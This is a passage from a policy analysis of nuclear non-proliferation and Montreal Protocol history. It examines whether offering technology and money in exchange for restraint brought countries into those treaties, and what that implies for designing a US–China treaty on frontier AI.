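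Miller offers a reason why both might be true. Some help with training or a small reactor adds to what a country can do and costs it little to lose. A power industry adds to its capability too, but it also gives the country a lot to lose and attracts foreign intelligence agencies. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they had an energy programme, and in 9 per cent of the years in which they did not. American intelligence also underestimated their weapons programmes less often, in 15 per cent of assessments compared with 52 per cent. (That comparison uses only declassified assessments, which may not be typical. The agencies were also much more likely to overestimate programmes in countries with power reactors, so they were more alarmed without being much more accurate.)

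The harder problem is selection, since countries neither sought nor received nuclear help at random. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help, so countries that received help could be more likely to have weapons programmes even if the help made no difference. This is a serious worry, because Fuhrmann himself found in his 2008 dissertation that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to.

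Brown and Kaplow used timing to try to separate cause from effect. Countries that received more fuel-cycle aid were somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, which suggests that the aid came first. But the evidence was weak by the usual statistical standards, and a government might start collecting useful technology years before it formally decides to build a bomb. Brown and Kaplow think the link in countries that already had programmes may exist because those countries sought out the most useful kinds of aid.

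Selection could also bias Miller's result in the opposite direction. If the United States had kept power reactors away from the most worrying countries, nuclear power would look less likely to lead to weapons than it is. Miller found two such attempts, in Libya and Iran, and only the one in Libya succeeded. Countries that chose nuclear power may also have been less interested in weapons, or easier to put pressure on. They were less open to trade and less likely to receive American aid, which would make most kinds of pressure harder, but they were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally. Statistical adjustment can't fully rule out selection bias.

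The choice of recipients also casts doubt on how far Atoms for Peace traded nuclear help for restraint. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that concern about the spread of weapons did little to explain which countries got help. Suppliers mostly gave it to strengthen allies and to support the enemies of their enemies. A country that could get a reactor because of its position in the Cold War had little reason to offer restraint in return.

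### Access first, restraint later

Access did sometimes lead to restraint that nobody had agreed in advance. Sweden is perhaps the best example. It set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly so that it could produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then worked out that reactors running on enriched American fuel would be cheaper. The United States deliberately kept the price of that fuel low and supplied it subject to inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up on building a bomb, but by then a weapons programme would have put its electricity plans at risk.

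Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea each needed something from their supplier every year and would have struggled to replace it, and the supplier was willing to stop providing it. All three were friendly with the United States, so Miller treats them as easy cases. In other countries, at least one of these conditions was missing. The United States never threatened France with sanctions over its bomb, and it waived its sanctions on Pakistan and India. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up their weapons would not end the sanctions against them, because those were also a response to apartheid.

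This kind of leverage also weakens as other suppliers appear. By 2017, American companies had won only four export sales among the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. The United States could still threaten a country's wider trade or its military protection, but a supplier without such power would have little leverage left.

Even when pressure succeeded, countries kept what they had learned. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Many could make a bomb fairly quickly if they decided to. The world has tolerated this because a country that could build a bomb still doesn't have one to use. Countries one step away from superintelligence would be harder to tolerate under an AI treaty.

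CIRUS was, in effect, the lump sum that Stafford and Trager warn against in their model. When Canada asked for a stricter promise in 1971, it had already delivered the reactor and had little left to offer in return. Founders of an AI treaty would face much the same problem if they shipped chips to other countries before agreeing on limits, because the chips would keep working for years without their help.

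## Did the right to peaceful nuclear technology bring countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Most of the evidence suggests that access to peaceful nuclear technology was a minor reason for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although some important countries might have stayed out if the treaty had threatened their civilian industries. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Unlike Atoms for Peace, it requires all but five of them to give up nuclear weapons altogether, wherever the material comes from. Diplomats often describe it as a bargain in which these countries gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. If the technology did bring them in, the treaty is the best precedent for offering AI in return for restraint.

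### What the two sides promised

The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Article II forbids every other member from making or acquiring them. Under Article III, these other members must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whereas the early American agreements covered only what the United States had supplied. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

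The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, official text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). They must do so "in conformity with" Article II and with Article I, which forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. This right stops other members from treating the ban on weapons as a ban on nuclear power, but it does not oblige anyone to sell a country a reactor.

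In the second paragraph, the parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially in member countries without nuclear weapons. But the paragraph does not specify any technology, sum of money or date, and the treaty has no tribunal to hear complaints. Suppliers decide how much exchange is possible, so a country that cannot buy what it wants will struggle to show that anyone has broken the treaty.

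### What non-nuclear countries asked for in 1967 and 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other governments spent the next ten months trying to improve them. On peaceful uses, the August draft offered only a right to exchange information. Mexico asked for a duty to help, and the next draft, in January 1968, included a clause on cooperation. After a debate at the UN that spring, the drafters added equipment and materials to the exchange, a promise to "facilitate" it, and a mention of the needs of developing regions. The non-nuclear countries won a broader promise, but it was no more precise than before.

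Countries with their own nuclear industries, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy, worried more about what they might lose. They feared inspectors would pick up industrial secrets and that companies in the five nuclear powers, which faced no inspections, would gain an advantage. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA. The drafters also let Euratom, the European nuclear community, negotiate safeguards for its members as a group.

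The non-nuclear countries got much less on security. Many wanted a guarantee against nuclear attack. They received a Security Council resolution in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union said they would seek action by the Council, where each of them had a veto. The non-nuclear countries did better on the treaty's duration. The superpowers wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy and others objected, and the final text set a first term of 25 years, with a review conference every five years. Non-nuclear members could therefore threaten not to renew the treaty if the five nuclear-weapon states failed to keep their promises. They gave up this leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

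The treaty also promised members a benefit that turned out to be worthless. Article V says that non-nuclear members should share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The preamble, as reproduced by the American nuclear security non-profit NTI, promises all parties even the "technological by-products" of bomb development. Peaceful nuclear explosions never became a practical technology, and no member ever received one. Founders of an AI treaty could make a similar mistake if they fix the benefits in the text, because nobody knows which uses of AI will matter in ten years.

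### Did Article IV persuade countries to join?

For more than twenty years, countries could buy nuclear technology without joining the treaty, which suggests that access was not the main reason for joining. Article III required suppliers to insist on safeguards for whatever they exported, but it let them sell to any country that accepted that condition. Several countries that stayed out bought power reactors.

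| Country | Joined the treaty | Nuclear power deals made while outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1987 | Several American reactors and a German one |
| South Africa | 1991 | Two French reactors, ordered in 1976 |
| Argentina | 1995 | A Canadian reactor, completed in 1984 |
| Brazil | 1998 | An American reactor, and a 1975 agreement with West Germany for up to eight more |
| India | Never | Two Russian reactors, first agreed in 1988 |
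| Pakistan | Never | Chinese reactors, the first agreed in 1991 |

Brazil's agreement with West Germany also included technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, which is more than most members could get. Joining would have brought these countries almost no extra access (A). Fuhrmann found that suppliers did not favour countries that had renounced the bomb.

Egypt is probably the best evidence that access to peaceful nuclear technology brought countries into the treaty. It signed in 1968 but refused to ratify while Israel stayed out. By 1981 it wanted to buy nuclear power stations, and the United States had made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards for all of a country's nuclear facilities. Egypt ratified that February and signed a cooperation agreement with Washington in June. However, it did not start building its first power reactor until 2022, with Russia as the supplier.

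The history of the negotiations suggests that Article IV also reassured countries that already had suppliers, such as West Germany and Japan. They needed to know that giving up the bomb wouldn't mean giving up their nuclear power industries, and they might well have refused to join without that assurance. So the article probably did more to keep R, the cost of restraint, low than to add to A. The 2025 AI draft similarly leaves existing models and research on particular applications unrestricted. A country with an AI industry might value those exemptions more than any gift of chips.

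### Alliances, neighbours and the low cost of restraint

Most members gave up very little by joining the treaty. By most counts, only about thirty countries have ever explored building nuclear weapons. The other members had never tried to get them, so even a vague promise of technology could have been enough to persuade them to join. Countries that could have built a bomb but gave up the option are a harder test of whether that promise worked. In most of these cases, security seems to have mattered more than technology.

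**West Germany** had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it relied on NATO for protection. It signed the treaty in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt's policy was to improve relations with the Soviet Union, which badly wanted West Germany to sign. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, after Euratom had agreed its terms with the IAEA.

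**Japan** signed in 1970 and took six years to ratify. It wanted safeguards no more intrusive than Euratom's, and many conservatives in its parliament were reluctant to permanently give up the option of building nuclear weapons. In August 1975 President Ford assured Prime Minister Miki that the United States would defend Japan against armed attack, whether nuclear or conventional. Japan ratified the following June.

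**Argentina and Brazil** had rival nuclear programmes and had both worked on enrichment in secret. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers in the 1980s, the two countries began visiting each other's plants, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect them and accepted full IAEA safeguards. The prospect of access to foreign nuclear technology may have helped persuade them to accept the safeguards, because West Germany, an important supplier to both, had announced in 1990 that new contracts would require them. By the time Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, membership required little beyond what they had already accepted.

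**South Africa** had built six nuclear bombs. Its government decided to dismantle them after Cuban troops began to leave Angola and the Soviet threat receded, while it was negotiating an end to apartheid and to its isolation. It joined the treaty in July 1991 but did not disclose the weapons until 1993.

The Argentine and Brazilian case differs from the free-riding that weakens climate treaties. If two rivals each want the bomb mainly because the other might get it, one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. The security a country gains from its own membership (S) can then be large. For the same reason, one rival's refusal can keep both out. Pakistan said for years that it would sign if India did, and India refused.

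India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. The treaty recognised China's arsenal but forbade India from having one, and the security assurances on offer were weak. Indian governments also objected on principle to permanently dividing countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Israel believed that its survival might depend on a bomb, and the United States stopped pressing it to join in 1969. For all three countries, R was far larger than anything Article IV could offer.

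### Did the superpowers force other countries to join?

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, think the usual story of a bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear countries is mostly wrong. They treat the treaty as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each superpower wanted to keep the bomb from the other's allies, but had less reason to deny it to its own. Pressing an ally to go without the bomb risked weakening the superpower's own side or pushing the ally towards its rival. Once both agreed to press their allies, each could do so at less risk.

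The theory fits West Germany well, because Moscow wanted a German commitment more than almost anything else in the treaty and Washington helped to obtain it. It also fits South Korea, which ratified in April 1975 while the United States and Canada were pressing it to give up a weapons programme. It explains much less well why countries joined in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Joint pressure also failed to bring in India, Pakistan and Israel, partly because Washington often had other priorities.

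If Coe and Vaynman are right, third states would join a US–China AI treaty mainly because they couldn't play the two founders against each other. Benefits would matter less, though they might make the pressure to join easier to accept. That pressure would require Washington and Beijing to keep cooperating, because a third state that expected them to fall out could refuse to join and wait for one of them to make an offer.

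Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign a promise not to build them, so members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have fewer weapons programmes even if joining didn't change anyone's behaviour. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by comparing countries that were similarly willing to accept such commitments, which they estimated from each country's record of joining other treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

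This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a general willingness to sign treaties may not reveal what a government privately thinks about the bomb. Japan, for example, might have stayed without nuclear weapons under American protection whether or not it ratified. In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) also concludes that the treaty restrained its members, and he has argued elsewhere that countries comply less when they see the rules failing to stop others. All of this evidence concerns the effect of the treaty as a whole, and a treaty can restrain its members even if the benefits it promised had little to do with why they joined.

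### What members have received

The IAEA delivers much of the help that Article IV promises by providing training, equipment and expert advice, mostly to developing countries, which it calls technical cooperation. According to the IAEA, this help reached 151 countries and territories in 2024 and focused mainly on health and nutrition, followed by food and agriculture. Typical projects help hospitals treat cancer with radiation or help farmers control insect pests.

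The programme had €135.4 million available that year, up from €78.9 million in 2015, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). That was about €900,000 per recipient if shared equally. A large power reactor costs several billion euros, so the programme can help a country train its regulators or plan a power station, but it cannot pay for the station. In 2026 the agency expects to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation, and its regular budget pays another €31.1 million to manage the programme. Verification, which is mostly safeguards, gets €171.4 million from the same budget, or 39 per cent of its operating money, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

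Members must pay into the regular budget, but contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund, the main source of aid, are voluntary. The agency sets a target (€96 million for 2024) and suggests a share for each country. In 2024, 111 of 177 members paid their share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Many of the 50 were poor, but they also included Spain and New Zealand. The United States and China together provided about two-fifths of what the fund received.

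Payments for 2025 reached 99.6 per cent of the target, which the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) had set at €98 million. But the programme's total new resources fell that year. At the IAEA's board in June 2026, the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc that includes most developing countries, complained that the programme's funding was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". They also objected to delays and refusals in supplying equipment, and to visa restrictions on their experts. Unpaid compulsory contributions to the IAEA's regular budget had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's total, according to a 2026 statement by the EU.

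The programme's greatest weakness as an incentive is that countries can benefit from it without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, but they belong to the IAEA, which is a separate organisation. All three pay into the fund, and Pakistan has received aid through the programme. In June 2026 India's ambassador delivered a G-77 and China statement that described the transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries as the IAEA's main statutory function.

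The bloc also rejects "any form of conditionality" for this aid. The IAEA has occasionally withheld it, as in 2007, when its board suspended 22 projects involving Iran after the Security Council imposed sanctions. But a programme that helps non-members and rarely punishes violations gives countries little reason to join the treaty or keep to it. Its recipients may approve of this, since they regard the aid as something they are owed for their development, not as a reward for restraint.

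### Export controls and the dispute over enrichment

Meanwhile, suppliers have made the more sensitive technologies harder to get. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments and sets common export rules by consensus. In 1992 its members decided to supply reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. This was the first serious penalty in nuclear trade for staying out of the treaty, but most countries had already joined.

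The group has stricter rules for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and the centrifuges that produce it can also make weapons material. Under the group's guidelines since 2011, suppliers should not export this technology to countries outside the treaty, or to treaty members that have not accepted additional inspections. A country can therefore meet all its treaty obligations and still be unable to find a seller.

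Whether Article IV includes a right to enrich uranium, which its text doesn't mention, is one of the longest-running disputes over the treaty. Iran reads the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy as covering the whole process of making fuel. The United States and Britain reply that the right depends on compliance with the ban on weapons and doesn't entitle anyone to a particular technology. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Other governments tolerate it partly because they trust those countries, which is hard to reconcile with a right that applies "without discrimination".

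AI negotiators could face the same argument if they promised a general right to peaceful AI. A country might claim that the right covered training its own large models for medicine or science, while the founders insisted that it covered only using models trained elsewhere. To avoid this, the negotiators would have to name the permitted activities and the limits on them, though precise terms would probably be harder to agree on.

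### An exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. The United States had lobbied hard for the exemption, mainly because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It also repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. In return it could buy reactors and uranium on the world market while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty.

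Supporters argued, reasonably, that partial safeguards were better than none and that India was never going to disarm. But members had given up nuclear weapons for access that India now received while keeping its weapons. India could also burn imported fuel in its power stations and save its own scarce uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and didn't get it, although China kept selling it reactors, arguing that older contracts allowed the sales.

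No member left the treaty in response to India's exemption, which fits the view that access was not what kept most of them in. This is only weak evidence, since a country that left would not have received India's terms. The exemption suggests that the founders of an AI treaty might eventually abandon a rule against trading with outsiders. A large country that refused to join could reasonably hope that one of the founders would someday care more about good relations with it than about getting it to sign.

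### A separate deal with the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made the opposite choice. It wanted nuclear power and knew that suppliers would be nervous about reactors in the Gulf, so in 2008 it announced that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. A 2009 agreement with the United States made this promise legally binding. That December the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. Their design contained American technology, so the sale depended on American consent. The last reactor entered commercial operation in 2024, and together they produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

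This is much closer to an access-for-restraint bargain than Article IV is. Each side knew what it would give and receive, and the UAE got something it couldn't easily have bought without American consent. The UAE also promised much more than the treaty required. But R was low because it had no enrichment plant to close, and it had other reasons to please Washington because it relied on the United States for military protection. Jordan and Saudi Arabia were later unwilling to accept the same terms. Of the countries that later signed cooperation agreements with Washington, only Taiwan accepted a similar legal ban.

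The UAE also secured the right to ask for any better terms that the United States later gives another country in the Middle East. A similar clause in an AI treaty would reassure countries that joined early that those holding out would not get a better deal. It would also mean that the founders give up more when they make concessions to an important holdout, because they would have to offer the same concessions to everyone else.

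### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members again disagreed about peaceful uses at their latest five-yearly review, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. In the committee on peaceful uses, Britain said that the treaty "does not confer a standalone right to uranium enrichment". Iran answered that the right to peaceful uses was unconditional, and that the treaty set no upper limit on enrichment, so even uranium enriched to 60 per cent was not in itself illegal. These statements come from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026).

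The same committee argued over export controls. China called for an end to "excessive and unreasonable restrictions", and Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting a member's access should have to be justified under the treaty and reviewed regularly. Cameroon's proposal would have given recipients some way to challenge a refusal, which Article IV lacks. Canada, Norway and Japan defended the controls, arguing that suppliers will cooperate more readily if they trust that nobody will misuse what they sell.

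The conference finally failed over a different dispute, about Iran. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft outcome document to eight pages and dropped many contested passages. The worst remaining problem was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats who attended, cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Viet decided not to put the text to a decision.

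Iran's complaint also bears on the value of Article IV. Iran's representative argued that the treaty depends on an assurance that nobody will attack peaceful nuclear sites. The treaty contains no such promise, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. But a government deciding whether to open its facilities to inspectors will still notice that inspections did not protect Iran's facilities from attack.

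This was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome, which had never happened before. The next conference is due in 2031, and the members' legal obligations remain in force, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) argues that a treaty also depends on its members' continued acceptance, and rejects as "self-soothing" some observers' earlier claim that this one could function perfectly well without an agreed document. Near the end of the conference, according to a United Nations transcript, Japan described non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses as "a single interdependent whole". If other members see the treaty that way, generous aid for hospitals and farms will not make up for the disarmament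 they were promised in 1968.

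## What made China and India join the Montreal Protocol?

China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its members agreed to pay the extra costs of complying, and the payments were probably decisive. But the treaty also threatened to cut off non-members' trade in the restricted chemicals, and by 1990 companies had started to sell substitutes. A treaty on frontier AI could copy the payments and the threat, but nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model.

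### Why the 1987 treaty needed both countries

The protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, stable and then found in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In the original 1987 version, rich countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

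Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs, around twenty times as much per person as developing countries. China and India had therefore done little to cause ozone depletion. But they had more than a third of the world's population, and their demand for refrigeration was growing fast. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Forecasters expected the two countries to use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008.

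Getting China and India to join on the 1987 terms would not have solved this problem. The original treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person (*Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty). China and India had about two billion people between them, so they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year without breaking any rule, about half of what the whole world used in 1986.

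Both governments thought the countries that had damaged the ozone layer should pay to repair it. A Chinese environment official admitted that China, with a fifth of the world's people, would suffer most if the layer broke down, but said the country would keep making ozone-depleting chemicals because it wanted to modernise. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. India also worried about having to buy them from Western patent holders, especially since some were only stopgaps that a later agreement would ban too. The 1987 text promised developing countries help but did not specify an amount.

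### What the members offered in London

By the time the members met in London in June 1990, scientists had shown that halving CFC use would not save the ozone layer. Rich countries agreed to stop using CFCs completely by 2000. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, which gave them until 2010, but they now had to give up CFCs instead of halving their use. This increased R, the cost of restraint, so the members had to offer more in return.

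The Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. Its terms, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, allowed up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". The terms don't name China or India, but accounts of the deal often say the extra money depended on their joining, and the delegates clearly had them in mind. At the parties' second meeting, in 1990, the head of the UN Environment Programme said that two of the countries still outside had over a third of the world's people. Britain offered $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). In December 1992, after China and India had both joined, a British minister called it the "US$240 million fund" (Hansard, 1992).

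Rich members paid into the fund according to the UN's scale for sharing its own costs, with the American share capped at 25 per cent, or $13.3 million a year. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, this money had to come on top of existing aid. The United States had at first opposed the fund because it feared having to pay for other environmental problems in the same way. The final text said that the fund set no precedent, but later environmental treaties copied it (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*).

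Members promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes to developing countries on "fair and most favourable conditions". This fell short of India's demand for guaranteed transfers, because governments did not own the patents. The promise is almost as vague as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike that treaty, however, the Protocol had a fund that could pay for patents, designs and royalties, so developing countries had a way to get the technology even if its owners would not give it away.

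The amended treaty, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), stated that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and the transfer of technology. A country that had taken all practicable steps but couldn't comply because the support had not arrived could notify the secretariat. The members would then decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then nobody could start proceedings against that country for breaking the treaty. This clause gave recipients some protection if donors stopped paying, whereas conditions on support usually protect only the donor.

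An executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries ran the fund. If they couldn't reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. This stopped donors from imposing terms on recipients and recipients from voting themselves more money. The parties adopted the same voting rule for speeding up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covered. Such a change would bind even countries that voted against it, but it couldn't pass unless most of the developing countries voting supported it.

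Neither country joined in London, although some histories say China did. India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend the new text to their governments. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992.

### How the fund calculates a payment

The fund pays "all agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears by complying with the treaty. Suppose a company uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to make insulating foam and wants to switch to another chemical. This example uses invented amounts but follows the fund's method.

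| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, patents, training and safety measures | $1,000,000 |
| Subtract improvements that have nothing to do with replacing CFCs | −$200,000 |
| Add two years of extra running costs, after savings | +$200,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,000,000 |
| Subtract the share of a 25 per cent owner from a rich country | −$250,000 |
| Grant | $750,000 |

The new chemical might cost more than CFC-11 for as long as the factory runs, but the fund covers extra running costs only for a transition period. The grant comes to $7.50 for each kilogram of CFC-11 the factory used in a year. In 1995 the committee set a limit of $7.83 per kilogram for this kind of foam, so the project would narrowly qualify for the full amount. A company with costs above the limit would have to pay the difference itself.

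The word "agreed" therefore matters as much as "all". In the late 1990s, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, an Indian account of the treaty's first decade, put the net cost of India's phase-out at around $1.6 billion. The fund had approved about $24 million for India over the previous four years. The larger figure covers the whole phase-out, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but India clearly could not count on receiving all it thought it was owed.

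### Was it the money?

The order of events suggests that the fund mattered a great deal. The 1987 treaty already had a grace period and a ban on trade with non-members, but China and India stayed out. Both countries joined within two years of the members adding the fund, the technology clause and the new voting rules. *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund*, a 1996 study by DeSombre and Kauffman, calls the fund a "partial success story", and DeSombre later described it as what made universal membership possible. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* concludes that access to the fund was a major reason for China's ratification.

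The official record of the London meeting lists Brazil as already a member, along with Malaysia, Thailand and many other developing countries, so DeSombre is mistaken in giving Brazil as another example of a country that joined after the fund was set up. These countries may have expected money to follow, but they joined before the fund existed.

The trade ban took effect in stages, so it may have influenced China and India's decisions to join even though they had at first refused. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. They were also due to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, by January 1992 and to ban imports of those products from non-members soon afterwards. Most of these restrictions were years away when China and India refused to join in 1987, but India eventually joined six months before the export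 ban began.

DeSombre argues that the trade ban alone could not have persuaded countries that made their own CFCs to join. China and India didn't need to import the chemicals, and could have traded with each other and other non-members. This argument is stronger for the chemicals themselves than for products made with them. China's refrigeration industry had substantial exports, and Pfluger lists keeping those markets among China's reasons for joining. India exported much less, but Pfluger thinks the threat of sanctions still influenced it. The threat also grew as more countries joined, because fewer were left to trade with outside the treaty.

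Judging by the condition for joining, qA + S + P ≥ R, money alone would probably not have been enough. Suppose restraint costs a country 40 units (R) and the fund promises to pay all 40 (A). If the country is 90 per cent confident of getting the money (q), the promise is worth 36. The country will then join only if its own contribution to saving the ozone layer (S) and the fear of losing trade (P) are together worth at least 4. A fund that pays only extra costs can therefore remove most of the reason to refuse, but the country also needs some other reason to join. Barrett likewise argues that side payments work best when backed by an effective threat.

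The fund also made the threat easier to defend. Banning trade with poor countries because they couldn't afford to comply would have looked unfair. Once rich countries had offered to pay, a country that still refused to join had a weaker case against a ban.

### Substitutes and the companies that made them

Most substitutes for CFCs were not yet available when the treaty was signed in 1987, so its success did not depend on having them at the start. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. In 1988 DuPont, AT&T and other companies announced competitively priced substitutes for uses such as electronics and food packaging, and more followed in the early 1990s. The prospect of regulation made substitutes worth developing because it guaranteed a market for them.

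By the time China and India had to decide, substitutes for CFCs were available, so both countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. This lowered R for both countries and made the incremental cost small enough for other countries to pay. Without substitutes, the fund would have had to compensate two billion people for going without modern refrigeration.

The producers' interests explain the behaviour of rich countries better than that of China and India. American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) how American industry came to support international controls. Companies that sold substitutes also gained from a treaty that forced other countries to buy them, and much of the fund's money was spent on equipment and expertise from rich countries.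 However, the companies' enthusiasm gave India a reason to be suspicious.

Domestic politics helps explain why India took a year longer than China. China's environment agency expected to gain staff and authority from running the funded projects, and its scientists had been pressing for action since 1986. In India, around two-thirds of the users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government couldn't easily find, let alone convert. The environment ministry expected the phase-out to be costly and unpopular, and critics called foreign funding for it "green imperialism". An equal vote on how to spend the money probably made the funding easier to accept.

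### What the fund paid for

By 2005 the fund had approved $1.74 billion for about 5,000 projects in 139 countries, according to *The Montreal Protocol Partnerships* (2005). The total has since passed $4 billion. China and India both stopped making CFCs for most uses before the 2010 deadline. The world has phased out more than 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty covers.

Before that, the settlement gave countries a reason to use more CFCs. The treaty based each developing country's later limit on its average consumption in 1995–97, and the fund would pay to convert whatever factories the country had. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one factory making halons, which are ozone-destroying chemicals used to put out fires, while it was building others, which the rules allowed at the time. The committee later refused such requests, required countries to show that their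 total consumption would fall, and stopped paying to convert factories built after July 1995. For China, it also began to fund phasing out a chemical across a whole industry instead of one factory at a time, which made it harder to close one plant and open another.

Recipients could also threaten delay to ask for more money. In 1999 Malaysia said it would have to postpone its phase-out of CFCs unless more funding became available. DeSombre warned at the time that developing countries' bargaining power would grow with their production, because rich countries had almost stopped making the chemicals.

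The fund is still running, partly because in 2016 the members added HFCs to the treaty, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The members agreed on just under $1 billion for the fund for 2024–2026, the largest amount so far, according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

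The Ozone Secretariat called the $695 million replenishment adequate, but many delegates said it fell short of their needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Large unspent balances give donors some reason to pay less. Still, donors have just agreed to little more than half of the experts' lowest estimate, and a recipient would notice this when deciding how far to trust a promise of support (q).

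### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was probably making CFC-11 illegally.

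Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how wind carries gases. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Rigby and colleagues couldn't rule out other sources because the stations covered only part of the world.

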